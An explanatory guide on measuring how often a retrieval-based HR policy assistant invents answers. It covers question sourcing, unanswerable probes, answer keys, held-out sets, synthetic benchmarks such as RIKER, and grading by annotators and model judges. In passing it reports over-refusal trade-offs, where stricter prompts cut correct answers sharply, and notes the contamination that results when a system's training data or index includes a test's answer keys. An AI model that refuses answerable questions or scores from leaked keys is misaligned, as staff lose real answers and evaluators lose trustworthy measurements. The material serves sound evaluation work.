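The cheapest method is to give a language model one document at a time and ask for a question and its answer. This spreads the questions evenly over the documents, including those that nobody reads. Cohen and colleagues generated one question for each of 6,221 Wix help articles. About a third of the articles cover features that Wix did not support, so presumably about a third of the questions do too. Kucia and Gawlik compared their student questions with 1,851 that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the same site. Class schedules made up 27% of the students' questions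 and 8% of the generated ones, while thesis procedures made up 1% and 6%. No generated question fell into the academic calendar category. A model that writes questions from documents also never produces an unanswerable one unless the evaluator arranges for it.

The bigger problem for a hallucination test is that generated questions tend to reuse the document's wording. A model that has just read "carry-forward of annual entitlement" is likely to ask "How many days of annual entitlement may an employee carry forward?" Nearly every content word of that question is in the passage, so the search finds the passage at once. The employee who wrote "roll over my holiday" used none of those words and the search failed, but the generated question would not reveal that failure.

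Several studies have found large differences of this kind. In Warsaw, the search systems placed the right page in the top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, depending on the system, and for 53–55% of the student questions that had a right page. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. The gap remained when Kucia and Gawlik used random samples of the generated questions that were the same size as the student set.

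Cohen and colleagues scored a keyword search from 0 to 1 on how much of the information needed for the answer it returned. The search scored 0.95 on the generated questions, 0.73 on the customers' questions and 0.55 on a third set of 200 questions that a model had condensed from support chats. Questions that need more than one article make retrieval harder, but they are unlikely to be the main cause of the two lower scores, because they make up 27% of the customers' questions and only 14% of the condensed ones, which scored lower.

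Deliberately indirect wording has a similar effect. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has one group of generated questions with moderate keyword overlap and another with roundabout phrasing. Each question needed only one document. With keyword search, the system answered 79% of the first group correctly and 45% of the second. Even with embeddings, accuracy fell from 50% to 33%.

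An evaluator who has to use generated questions can reduce the overlap. The generation prompt in *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) forbids copying exact phrases from the document's title, and *OBLIQ-IR* (2026) extends this to names and rare words. *OBLIQ-IR* also measures the share of a question's content words that appear in its source document. For the policy assistant, the evaluator can calculate this share for a sample of logged questions and reject generated questions that are far above it.

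The bias does not always make an assistant look better. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, studied the search system of the Danish national encyclopedia, whose users mostly type a topic, such as "human anatomy", that closely matches an article. The generated questions were longer and used a wider vocabulary. Over 90% of them appeared to need rewriting by a language model before the search, whereas an ordinary search returned sources for 72% of real questions. The 72% counts any source returned, whether or not it was the right one. No standard discount can therefore turn a rate measured on generated questions into a rate for real ones.

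Generated questions can still help in choosing retrieval settings. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found that, on four datasets, generated questions produced much the same ranking of retrieval settings as human-written ones, but did not reliably rank the models that write the answers. The retrieval result may not hold everywhere. In Warsaw, a slower combination of keyword and embedding search did better on the generated questions but had no advantage on the students' questions.

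For the policy assistant, most of the test questions should come from the log. If the log has too few questions in the rare strata, HR specialists can add more, ideally by adapting questions from their inbox. Generating a question for each of the 400 policies is also worthwhile as a separate check that the assistant can find every document, but the results should not count towards the hallucination rate.

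### Making an unanswerable question

An unanswerable question is a good test when it looks answerable. For example, an employee might ask the policy assistant for the date by which staff must use carried-over leave. The search returns the leave policy, which is relevant but does not contain the date. A question about the offside rule is a much weaker test, because the search finds nothing close and refusing is easy.

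The log is again the best source of unanswerable questions. Where it has too few, an expert can take an answerable question and change a detail until the policies no longer cover it. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for HERB, a test set built around an invented software company. It pairs realistic questions with projects whose records lack the evidence, for example asking for links to demos of competitors' products when the team had never discussed competitors. Systems that could search in several steps recognised between 6% and 64% of the 699 unanswerable questions, depending on the language model.

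Peng and colleagues automated another method, in which software extracts topics from the corpus, finds recent news articles on the same topics and has a model write questions from the news. It then searches the corpus with each question and keeps the question if a model finds no answer in the passages returned. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this to partly unanswerable questions, for which the corpus has only some of the facts. An example for the policy assistant is "How much leave can I carry over, and when do I have to use it by?" The right reply gives the limit and declines to give a date, but a model that has found the limit may well make up the date. On the full set, systems using three leading models of 2025 responded acceptably to only 23–28% of the questions.

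Checking that an answer is absent is harder than checking that it is present. The checks used by Peng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues both depend on a search, in Liu's case for the ten most relevant passages. If the search misses the answer, the question is wrongly labelled unanswerable. The assistant's own search is the worst one to use, because it would mislabel the questions whose answers the assistant fails to find, and the assistant would then get credit for refusing them.

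A corpus of 400 policies is small enough for a more thorough check:

1. An HR specialist searches the folder using every synonym staff might use, and records the search terms.
2. A language model reads each policy in full and lists anything that bears on the question. For the 98 unanswerable questions in the two sets, this takes 39,200 short readings.
3. The specialist looks at everything on the list and discards the question if any of it provides an answer.
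4. The person responsible for the policy confirms that the documents do not cover the point.

Khoeurn and colleagues recorded a reason and a search note for each of their ten unanswerable questions. They acknowledge that the notes do not rule out an answer in the corpus to some reading of a question. For example, "By what date do I have to use the days?" would become answerable if another policy said that all leave expires at the end of the year, even if that policy never mentioned carry-over.

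The test needs answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones, to catch an assistant that simply refuses. Without access to HERB's documents, GPT-4o was credited with recognising 89% of the unanswerable questions but could answer almost none of the others. The model's instructions involve the same trade-off. In one of Peng and colleagues' experiments, a moderately strict prompt raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 62% to 86% but reduced correct answers to answerable ones from 49% to 44%. The strictest prompt reached 88%, but correct answers fell to 16%.

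### Answer keys and the second expert

Every test question needs an answer key that a grader can use without searching the folder. For the parental-leave question, the key would contain the reference answer (everything carries over), the exact paragraph with the exception, and the document's title, date and page. It should also list likely errors, such as applying the five-day limit. Sun and colleagues include similar warnings in some of their keys to catch systems that have used the wrong document. An unanswerable question has no supporting passage, so its key contains the search record instead.

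Answering one question often requires several passages. Khoeurn and colleagues recorded 214 passages for their 90 answerable questions. Claude Fable 5.1 drafted the questions and answer keys, and it looked for evidence using exact text search rather than the embedding index that the tested systems would use. This was sensible because the keys might otherwise have contained only passages that the index finds easily.

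A second expert should check every key. This check is probably most reliable if the second expert answers the question from the documents before seeing the first expert's answer, since people readily accept a plausible draft. Reviewers of published sets usually look at a finished answer instead. A professor of management information systems checked all 100 of Khoeurn and colleagues' items this way. For the customers' questions in WixQA, three colleagues voted on each answer, and two senior experts then reviewed the whole set. For WixQA's questions condensed from chats, annotators also followed the instructions in each answer to see whether they solved the problem, which can catch errors that reading alone would miss. Yu and colleagues' annotators consulted answers from three language models while writing the final keys. This saves time but could carry the models' mistakes into the keys.

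Errors in the answer keys limit how low a hallucination rate the test can measure. Two experts judged over 90% of a sample of 250 generated WixQA pairs to be correct and relevant. That is good enough for training a search system, but if 5% of the keys are wrong, those errors could obscure a 2% hallucination rate unless graders check answers against the documents.

Some errors in the key will appear only when the assistant gives a better answer than the key does. Sun and colleagues expect this and treat their keys as revisable. They ran three different search systems over their corpus of about 500,000 documents, had models judge what each one found, and discarded the questions whose keys needed correcting. For the policy assistant, the evaluator should recheck the keys for a random sample of passed answers as well as for failed ones. Rechecking only the failures would remove the errors that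 count against the assistant and keep those that count in its favour.

### Questions the developers never see

Developers need some questions to work with, and they will adjust the search and the prompt until the assistant answers those questions well. Its score on them then overstates how well it will answer new ones. The plan for the policy assistant therefore gives developers 200 questions and holds back 500.

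The evaluator should draw the held-back questions first, then remove their near-duplicates from the developers' set. Staff ask the same things in slightly different words, so a random split alone would put "can i roll over my holiday" in one set and "can I roll my leave over" in the other. Removing near-duplicates from the held-back set instead would make it less representative, because it would take out the most common questions.

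Someone outside the development team should store the questions and answer keys in a place the assistant doesn't index. If the assistant could retrieve the keys, it would soon be answering the test questions from them. In Khoeurn and colleagues' test, the systems received only the text of each question. Running the test can also expose the questions, because developers or the vendor may be able to read the assistant's logs, and a held-back set loses value with repeated use.

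### Published sets and private documents

An evaluator can borrow methods from the published enterprise sets, although their questions concern other organisations' documents.

| Set | Documents | Questions | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKRAG, from Yu and colleagues | 5,000 public company documents, 3,620 after cleaning | 1,347, written by people reading the documents | The best single embedding model found 84% of the supporting passages in its top ten |
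| WixQA, from Cohen and colleagues | 6,221 public help articles | 200 from customers, 200 condensed from chats, 6,221 generated | GPT-4o with embedding search scored 0.85, 0.77 and 0.87 for factuality |
| HERB, from Choubey and colleagues | 39,190 invented messages, documents and records | 815 answerable, 699 unanswerable | The best search system averaged 33 out of 100 on the answerable questions |
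| EnterpriseRAG-Bench, from Sun and colleagues | About 500,000 invented documents | 500 in ten types, 20 of them unanswerable | 69% correct with keyword search, 51% with embeddings |
| MARO, from Khoeurn and colleagues | 245 public policy reports | 100, 10 of them unanswerable | A simple RAG system refused about a fifth of the answerable questions |

The results are not comparable, and they mostly measure correctness or retrieval rather than hallucination. Even the unanswerable questions vary widely in difficulty. All three systems that Sun and colleagues tested passed all 20 of theirs, while most systems failed on HERB's. The newer language model, GPT-5.4, probably explains part of this difference, but how the questions were made may matter as much.

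None of the five sets uses a working company's confidential files. Sun and colleagues explain that nobody can release a real collection of comparable size and variety without compromising confidentiality. The drawback of public documents is that a model may have been trained on them. On EKRAG, the small model Llama3-8B scored 0.63 for correctness without documents and 0.945 with five passages. On HERB, which uses an invented company, GPT-4o averaged under 5 out of 100 without documents. For private policies, scores without documents should be closer to HERB's, except where the policies follow common practice.

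When an organisation keeps its documents private, outsiders cannot find errors in the answer key, object that a question is ambiguous or run a competing assistant on the same test. Small errors are common even in published work. Yu and colleagues give the size of EKRAG as 1,347 questions, then 1,348, and in their conclusion 3,200. Outsiders can resolve a discrepancy like this by counting the questions only if the set is released. Lawyers have to take Thomson Reuters' internal accuracy figure on trust for the same reason.

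The employer can keep its documents private and still publish the description of the question population, the table of strata, the instructions for writing answer keys and a few questions with harmless content. If it also publishes hashes of the questions and documents before the test, an auditor can later check that nobody swapped them. To judge whether the questions are any good, the auditor has to sign a confidentiality agreement, draw perhaps 50 questions at random and check their answer keys against the policies.

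## Writing test documents whose facts are known in advance

Confirming that 400 real policies contain no deadline for carried-over leave takes a lot of work. An evaluator can avoid this by inventing the facts first, then producing documents from them and asking questions about those facts. For example, if a table of invented policies gives a carry-over limit of seven days and has no entry for a deadline, the evaluator already knows that the right answers are "seven days" and "the policy gives no deadline".

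Invented documents also guard against contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes a test's documents or questions. The model can then score well by answering from memory instead of reading. It cannot have memorised a document that a program generated from random names and numbers after the model was trained. Rewording the questions makes contamination harder to detect but does not prevent it. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites earlier research in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test questions reached the scores of GPT-4, a much stronger model.

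### How RIKER turns facts into a test

Roig's own test, RIKER, works this way. Its documents are commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, all from an invented business world. Software builds and scores the test in five steps:

1. It creates shared lists of people, companies and addresses.
2. It fills a database with facts about them, such as who rents from whom, at what price, and which optional clauses each lease has or lacks.
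3. It turns the database records into documents using templates, varying the tone, the order of sections and the standard wording at random. No language model takes part.
4. It writes questions and computes their answers from the database. A landlord's total monthly rent, for example, takes one database query.
5. It compares each reply with the stored answer. The question prescribes a format, such as "Reply with only the number", so that a simple program can do this.

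The shared lists keep the documents consistent. If the software invented each document separately, two documents might name different managers for the same employee, and a question about who manages that employee would have no single right answer. In RIKER, the agent who closed a lease is the same person in the field report and the staff evaluation.

Changing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, produces a completely new set of documents. Roig built four sets with the same settings to see whether scores depended on the particular set. The overall accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the better models, stayed between 82.9% and 84.4%. The rate of invented answers sometimes varied more. In a separate check with four sets of questions about the same documents, Qwen3-235B invented answers to 11.2% of the relevant questions in one set and 18.5% in another. An evaluator who wants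 to measure hallucination should therefore generate several sets. Roig also warns that generating new documents gives little protection if the templates and name lists are too small, because the new documents will resemble the old ones.

### Twelve levels of question

RIKER's questions come in twelve levels. In the main test, about half concern a single document, 40% require combining several, and 10% are probes, which have no answer in the documents.

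| Level | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a stated fact | What is the monthly rent? |
| 2 | Make a small inference | How long is the lease, given its start and end dates? |
| 3 | Find a fact in an optional section | What is the pet deposit? |
| 4 | Match several conditions in one document | Who was the agent for X's lease with Y that began on a given date? |
| 5 | Count | How many leases does X have? |
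| 6 | Add or average | What is the total monthly rent across all leases? |
| 7 | Compare | Does X or Y have more leases? |
| 8 | List | Who are all of X's tenants? |
| 9 | Combine facts in steps | When does X's most recent lease end? |
| 10 | Reason about dates | How many leases were active in the third quarter of 2024? |
| 11 | Probe: something that does not exist | What is the rent on a lease between two invented parties who appear nowhere? |
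| 12 | Probe: a field left out of a document | What is the early termination fee in a lease that has none? |

For level 11, the software takes names from the unused part of its lists, so they look like the names in the documents. Any specific answer must be invented, because the model had nothing to misread. Level 12 questions are closer to what staff ask. The model has the lease, and many leases include a termination fee, just as many leave policies include a deadline.

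Roig defines the fabrication rate as the share of probes that receive a specific answer. This rate leaves out wrong answers to questions at levels 1 to 10, which can also be hallucinations. Roig excludes levels 5 to 10 from all hallucination measures because a wrong count may come from bad arithmetic or a missed document.

### The March 2026 study

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, applied RIKER to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The study processed 172 billion tokens. Each model received the whole set of documents in its prompt, at lengths of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens where it could handle them. Roig used four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and ran every configuration eight times.

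| Length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% (GLM 4.5) | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% (GLM 4.5) | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% (Qwen3 Next 80B) | 0 |

These rates are best cases because Roig took each model's lowest rate across all temperatures and types of hardware. GLM 4.5's fabrication rate was 1.88% at the settings that gave it its best overall accuracy on the shortest documents. The median model's best rate at that length was about 25%.

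Part of the rise at 200,000 tokens, the longest length, is due to the absence of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens. Length still mattered for some of the models that remained. GLM 4.6 started at 7.04% and reached 69.53% at 200,000 tokens, while Qwen3 Next 80B started at the same rate and reached only 10.25%.

The study also measured the ability to find facts separately from the ability to avoid inventing them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts in a single document, with 91.5% and 90.2% of answers correct at their best settings. But on the probes, GLM 4.5 Air invented an answer 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 49.5% of the time. The two models would have scored nearly the same on a test made up only of answerable questions about single documents.

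Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. A setting above zero gave a lower fabrication rate than zero in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, although many developers use zero to make answers more reliable. At zero, some models were also more likely to repeat themselves endlessly on long documents.

In Roig's first RIKER study, GLM 4.5 invented nothing at 32,000 tokens, which Roig described as "perfect hallucination resistance". That test had 110 questions, so only about 11 were probes, and eight runs gave about 88 answers to them. Because the runs repeated the same probes, those answers carried less information than answers to 88 different probes would have. In a larger check in the same study, with 150 probes in each of four question sets, the model's hallucination rate was 2.1%.

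Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company whose partner Signal65 lent the hardware. Roig acknowledges that nobody had replicated the findings with a different test. The study also left out closed models such as GPT and Claude, and newer models soon overtook those it covered. In June 2026, *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* (Lewis, 2026) reported Signal65's results for 91 models. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-397B handled 99.7% of the probes correctly and GPT-5.4 handled 99.3%. The lowest error rate at that length had fallen from about 10% to 0.3% within three months of Roig's paper. GLM also has newer versions, and CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, has assessed one of them, GLM-5.2. Roig's March figures are therefore a poor guide to how a model bought today will perform.

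### Template prose and model-written prose

Roig notes that RIKER's documents lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting, specialist jargon and sources that contradict each other. Contradictory sources matter most for the policy assistant, whose folder contains an outdated leave policy and could contain two current policies that conflict. A template generator can include such cases if the database stores two dated versions of a policy and records which one applies.

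Generated records can also make a question too easy by accident. Suppose an invented policy lets everyone carry over seven days, including people back from parental leave. If a question asks how many days someone back from parental leave can carry over, an assistant that ignores the leave will still answer correctly. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, check for this in the databases of a generated company by running deliberately careless programs, such as one that drops a condition from the question. If one of these programs answers correctly, the question needs replacing or its data needs changing. They also plant near misses (records that meet every condition except one) and reject questions where a tie leaves two correct answers.

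The same team measured how artificial its generated business records looked. A detector searched for signs such as customers called Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, or the same filler sentence on hundreds of records. It flagged 55.2% of the records at first and none after five rounds of changes. But the team used the detector's results to decide what to fix, so a different detector might still flag some records. Gruenbaum and colleagues, whose company Eon makes the benchmark, concede that text from templates cannot match the variety and oddity of human writing.

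A language model writes more natural documents, but it can also add facts that are not in the database. *OrgForge* (2026) warns that such additions can make documents contradict each other and spoil the test. For example, a model asked to write a leave policy with no deadline might add "to be used by 31 March". A question about the deadline, meant to be unanswerable, would then have an answer, and the scoring program would mark a faithful reply as a hallucination. A program can check that every intended fact appears in the text, but somebody has to read it to find the unintended ones.

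*WinSyn* (2026) tries to limit the problem by planning a simulated workplace project in detail before generating the documents, and hiding the plan from the systems under test. But a collection of documents can be unrealistic even if its sentences sound natural. Sun and colleagues found that their model-written chat threads stayed on topic far more than real ones, with few tangents or misunderstandings. Templates are probably better for staff policies, which are already formal and repetitive.

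### Changing facts in copies of real documents

Another design changes selected facts in a copy of the real documents. The text stays realistic, and the changes show whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. Suppose the language model, given no documents, answers that employers pay 45 pence a mile for using a private car. The evaluator changes the rate to 38 pence in a copy of the travel policy and asks the assistant for the rate. An answer of 38 pence matches the edited policy, whereas 45 pence probably came from memory.

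*Encode Once, Answer Many*, a 2026 study of how models can absorb a document in advance, uses a stricter version. The researchers made two copies of a passage, changed one fact to a different invented value in each, and asked the same question about both. If the answer changes with the copy, the model is using the document. For the travel policy, the two values might be 38 and 52 pence.

Among published experiments of this kind, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) made the largest change to its source documents, replacing nearly every detail. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article, with different people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total casualties.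 The structure of the text and the reasoning needed for each question stayed the same.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Accuracy on simple look-up questions also fell for all nine, although the drop was statistically significant for only six. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model tested, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% over all questions, so its error rate rose by nearly 80%.

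The models rarely recited the original facts. Among wrong answers to the reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the original article, depending on the model. Familiar names and facts apparently help a model work through a text in some less direct way than recall, which Tighidet and colleagues don't explain. An evaluator who looked only for the original value would therefore miss most of the errors, since an answer of "83 pence" is just as unsupported as "45 pence".

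Edited copies take a lot of work. A model drafted the annotations and questions for *MemoReason*, but people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs, and the project took about two hours per document. At that pace, 400 policies would take 800 hours. The employer could instead edit perhaps 40 facts, choosing ones where the model, without documents, confidently gives an answer different from the edited value. Someone must change each fact everywhere it appears, including forms and summaries, or the test will contain an accidental conflict. The edited policies must also stay in a separate copy of the assistant, where no employee can find them.

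### What the rate means for the policy assistant

Suppose the supplier of the policy assistant reports a fabrication rate of 1.19% from a RIKER test. If the assistant invented answers to the same share of the 80,000 unanswerable questions it receives each year, it would give about 950 invented answers. The rate would not cover the other 920,000 questions, on which the assistant might misread a rule, miss an exception or use the 2023 policy. RIKER's overall accuracy score would not show how often it makes these errors, because 40% of the test's questions require counting, comparing or combining facts across documents, while staff mostly want to know what one rule says.

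Exact scoring can miss unsupported claims. A program can check "seven" against a database without the errors of a model judge, but only because the question asked for a single value. The policy assistant, however, answers in sentences. If it replies "Seven days, which you must use by 31 March", a program that extracts the number will pass the answer and miss the invented deadline. The share of wrong values could therefore be much lower than the share of answers containing an unsupported claim.

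Both RIKER studies also put all the documents in the prompt, so they involved no search. The policy assistant normally searches for a few passages and sends those to the model, so the results for 200,000 tokens are less relevant to it, and the quality of its search remains untested. The employer can easily test the search too by generating 400 invented policies, loading them into a separate copy of the assistant and asking the questions there. The evaluator could create thousands of probes for little more than the cost of running them.

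Roig argues that success on invented documents is necessary but not sufficient, because a system that cannot find known facts in them will fail on real ones. This is reasonable for large failures, since an assistant that invents answers to a fifth of the probes is not ready for staff. The argument is weaker for small differences, because the results from Tighidet and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar names and facts make a text harder to use. Clean templates probably make the measured hallucination rate too low, while unfamiliar content may make it too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger for this employer's policies, so the measured rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the real one.

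Generated documents are most useful for comparisons. The employer can run the same probes on two models, or before and after a change to the prompt, and generate new documents each time so that developers cannot tune the assistant to the old ones. An increase in invented answers is a reason to stop a release. The employer still has to estimate the hallucination rate for a million staff questions from the 500 held-back questions about the real policies, and somebody has to grade the answers claim by claim.

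## Grading answers for unsupported claims

After the assistant answers the 500 held-back questions, the next step is to decide which answers are hallucinated. A grader who reads each answer once and judges it as a whole will miss errors, because one invented date is easy to overlook in a fluent paragraph. A safer method is to split each answer into claims, find the passages relevant to each claim, label the claims and combine the labels into a verdict. People or software can do this, but both make mistakes.

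### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an employee asks how carrying over leave works. The search returns the paragraph of the current leave policy that sets a five-day limit and requires a manager's approval. It also returns the 2023 paragraph that allows ten days. The assistant replies: "You can carry over up to five days of unused leave, which you must use by 31 March. You don't need your manager's approval. If you have just come back from parental leave, you can carry over everything."

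The grader first rewrites the answer as claims that make sense on their own. For example, "which you must use by 31 March" becomes "Employees must use carried-over leave by 31 March". *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows the same steps. A language model splits one sentence at a time and keeps every negation, number, date and word such as "may" or "must", because losing one of these can change the label. The model sees only the answer at this stage, so the documents cannot influence how it words the claims.

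The grader then looks for evidence, starting with the passages in the answer key and those the search returned. If these don't settle a claim, the grader has to search the other current policies. A single passage can show that a claim is supported, but "not addressed" takes much longer to establish because the grader has to confirm that no current policy supports or contradicts the claim.

| Claim | Evidence in the current policies | Did the search return it? | Label |
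|---|---|---|---|
| Employees can carry over up to five days of unused leave | The carry-over paragraph sets this limit | Yes | Supported |
| Employees must use carried-over leave by 31 March | None | – | Not addressed |
| Employees do not need their manager's approval | The carry-over paragraph requires approval | Yes | Contradicted |
| Employees just back from parental leave can carry over everything | A later paragraph of the leave policy grants this | No | Supported |

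One contradicted or unaddressed claim makes the whole answer hallucinated, and this answer has two. RT4CHART applies the same strict rule.

The model never received the paragraph about parental leave, so it presumably guessed from common practice and happened to be right. The claim passes because the designated documents support it, although a grader who checked only the passages returned by the search would label it "not addressed". The grader should still record that the search missed the paragraph, because the developers need to know. The same guess would be wrong at an employer with no such exception.

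The 2023 paragraph contradicts the correct claim about five days, so it can also cause the opposite mistake, in which a grader rejects a correct claim. RT4CHART first checks each claim against overlapping groups of 25 sentences. If any group contradicts the claim, RT4CHART provisionally labels it contradicted, even if another group supports it. A second check against the full text can reverse the label. Grading against only the designated documents avoids the problem, because they exclude superseded policies.

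The second check also helps when the evidence is scattered. Yu and colleagues give the example of a claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. The evidence for it is spread across three sentences, which cover the eligible plan, the eligible users and the length of the extension. On a set of 408 answers, the software caught 72% of the hallucinated answers with the second check and 66% without it. On a larger set, it caught 92% with the check and 88% without it, but more of its flags were wrong with the check.

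Splitting the answers into claims also helped. When a single prompt asked the same language model to find unsupported text directly, it caught only 63% of the hallucinated answers among the 408. It was also far worse at locating the unsupported text, which matters to a developer who has to fix the fault.

### Two human graders

Even if software will do most of the grading, the evaluator needs human labels to measure how often the software is wrong. Graders follow written rules that define an unsupported claim and explain how to label difficult cases, with a worked example of each. They practise on answers outside the test and discuss their disagreements, and the evaluator clarifies the rules where needed. Two graders then label every test answer without seeing each other's labels. At six minutes an answer, 500 answers take each grader 50 hours.

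Individual graders can be unreliable even after training. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers, some with source texts as long as 94,000 characters. After 18 annotators completed two rounds of training with feedback, a single annotator's labels were right about 77% of the time, and labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. For the first third of the data, the researchers therefore collected two labels for each sentence, two more if those differed, and another two if there was still no clear majority. They then removed several weak annotators and had three people label each remaining answer.

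For the policy assistant, a third specialist can settle disagreements after seeing both graders' labels, their reasons and the passages they relied on. The evaluator should keep the graders' original labels, since agreement has to be calculated from them.

Raw agreement looks impressive when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two graders label a random sample of 500 answers. One flags 12, the other flags 10, and 7 of these are the same answers. They agree on those 7 and on the 485 that neither flagged, which is 492 out of 500, or 98.4%. However, two people who flagged 12 and 10 answers at random would also agree most of the time:

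- The chance that both flag an answer is 12/500 × 10/500, or 0.0005.
- The chance that both pass it is 488/500 × 490/500, or 0.9565.
- Agreement expected by chance is therefore about 0.957.

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.984 − 0.957) / (1 − 0.957) ≈ 0.63

The kappa of 0.63 describes the graders' agreement better than the 98.4%, since both flagged only 7 of the 15 answers that either flagged. To show this, the evaluator should publish all four counts (7 answers flagged by both graders, 5 and 3 flagged by one grader alone, and 485 flagged by neither). If the adjudicator confirms three of the eight disputed answers, the sample contains ten known hallucinated answers, or 2%. The adjudicator should also check a random sample of the 485, which still contain the errors that both graders missed.

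### RAGTruth and the errors its annotators missed

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a well-known public dataset, shows how many errors can remain after two people have checked every answer. It contains 17,790 responses from six language models of 2023. The models answered everyday questions using three web passages per question, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured records. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects marked the words that the source did not support. They sorted these into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions, and labelled each one evident or subtle. They also tagged additions that might be true, so that users could decide whether to count them.

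Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of the marked passages. Niu and colleagues did not correct these figures for chance. The final labels mark 43.1% of responses as hallucinated, and if each annotator flagged about that share, they would agree on about 51% of responses by chance. Kappa for whole responses would then be about 0.83, which is high for this kind of work.

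Later annotators nevertheless found many more hallucinations when relabelling 408 of the responses for Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*. Two new annotators reviewed each response, and the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865, according to Yu and colleagues, who used the dataset for the RT4CHART tests described above. Some of this increase may come from stricter rules or from splitting long passages into several short ones, but a tenfold difference is hard to explain unless the original annotators missed many errors.

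The RT4CHART team also relabelled RAGTruth's entire test set. A language model first flagged the 1,546 responses (about 58%) where its judgment differed from the original label. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged response independently and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The team kept the original labels for the other responses after checking 70 of them and finding over 98% correct. Under the new labels, 1.68 times as many responses count as hallucinated.

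High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are complete. Two people with the same instructions and a similar amount of time tend to overlook the same subtle additions, and kappa counts each shared oversight as agreement. If a detector correctly flags an error that the annotators missed, it is scored as a false alarm. Missed errors affect every result that relies on the original labels, including one paper's claim of eliminating 100% of hallucinations.

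Another weakness of RAGTruth as a test for detectors is that its hallucination rate varies by task. Hallucinations appear in 68.6% of its descriptions of restaurants and bars and 29.1% of its answers to questions. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of the task may therefore correlate with the hallucination label. A detector could score well partly by recognising the task, so someone testing a policy assistant should look only at the results for questions.

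### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether the first implies the second. Given the carry-over paragraph and the claim "Employees can carry over up to five days", it might return 0.97. The evaluator picks a threshold, often 0.5, and flags claims that score lower. These models cost little to run, and an organisation can run them on its own computers, which suits confidential policies. However, the score doesn't show which words in a claim are unsupported, and the choice of threshold can reverse the result.

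An automated judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. It receives the passages and either a claim or a whole answer, then assigns a label. The instructions used in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, discussed below, suggest checking whether one could truthfully put "according to the citation" before the statement. A judge can apply the employer's own rules and examples, and it can output explanations for its labels. Valjakka and colleagues found that a judge is also sensitive to the definition in its instructions.

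Evaluators sometimes check a judge by running it twice. Astrino, who relied on a single judge, regraded 50 answers with the same instructions and a slightly different temperature, and the hallucination labels matched 96% of the time. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still make the same mistake both times, such as overlooking an invented deadline.

Comparing a judge with another automated judge is a weak test of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that a judge matched 93% of labels that apparently came from the same model with slightly different instructions, but only 74% of human labels for the same answers.

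### How much the automated graders miss

A grader's sensitivity is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy combines the two and can be high even when the grader is useless. If 2% of answers are hallucinated, a grader that flags nothing is 98% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero.

Many studies publish precision, the share of flags that are correct, instead of specificity. Precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the test set, so it doesn't carry over to an assistant that hallucinates much less often. The specificities below are calculated from the published error counts or from precision, sensitivity and accuracy together.

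| Answers | Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIVIA+, from Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 82% | 71% |
| TRIVIA+, from Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, trained on labelled answers | 77% | 70% |
| RAGTruth questions with the original labels, from Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 86% | 79% |
| 408 relabelled RAGTruth responses, from Yu and colleagues | Vectara's detection model | 27% | 100% |
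| 900 general-knowledge answers, from Valjakka and colleagues | Entailment model, threshold 0.5 | 99% | 6% |
| 900 general-knowledge answers, from Valjakka and colleagues | GPT-5.4 as judge | 88% | 85% |
| 900 general-knowledge answers, from Valjakka and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | 86% | 89% |

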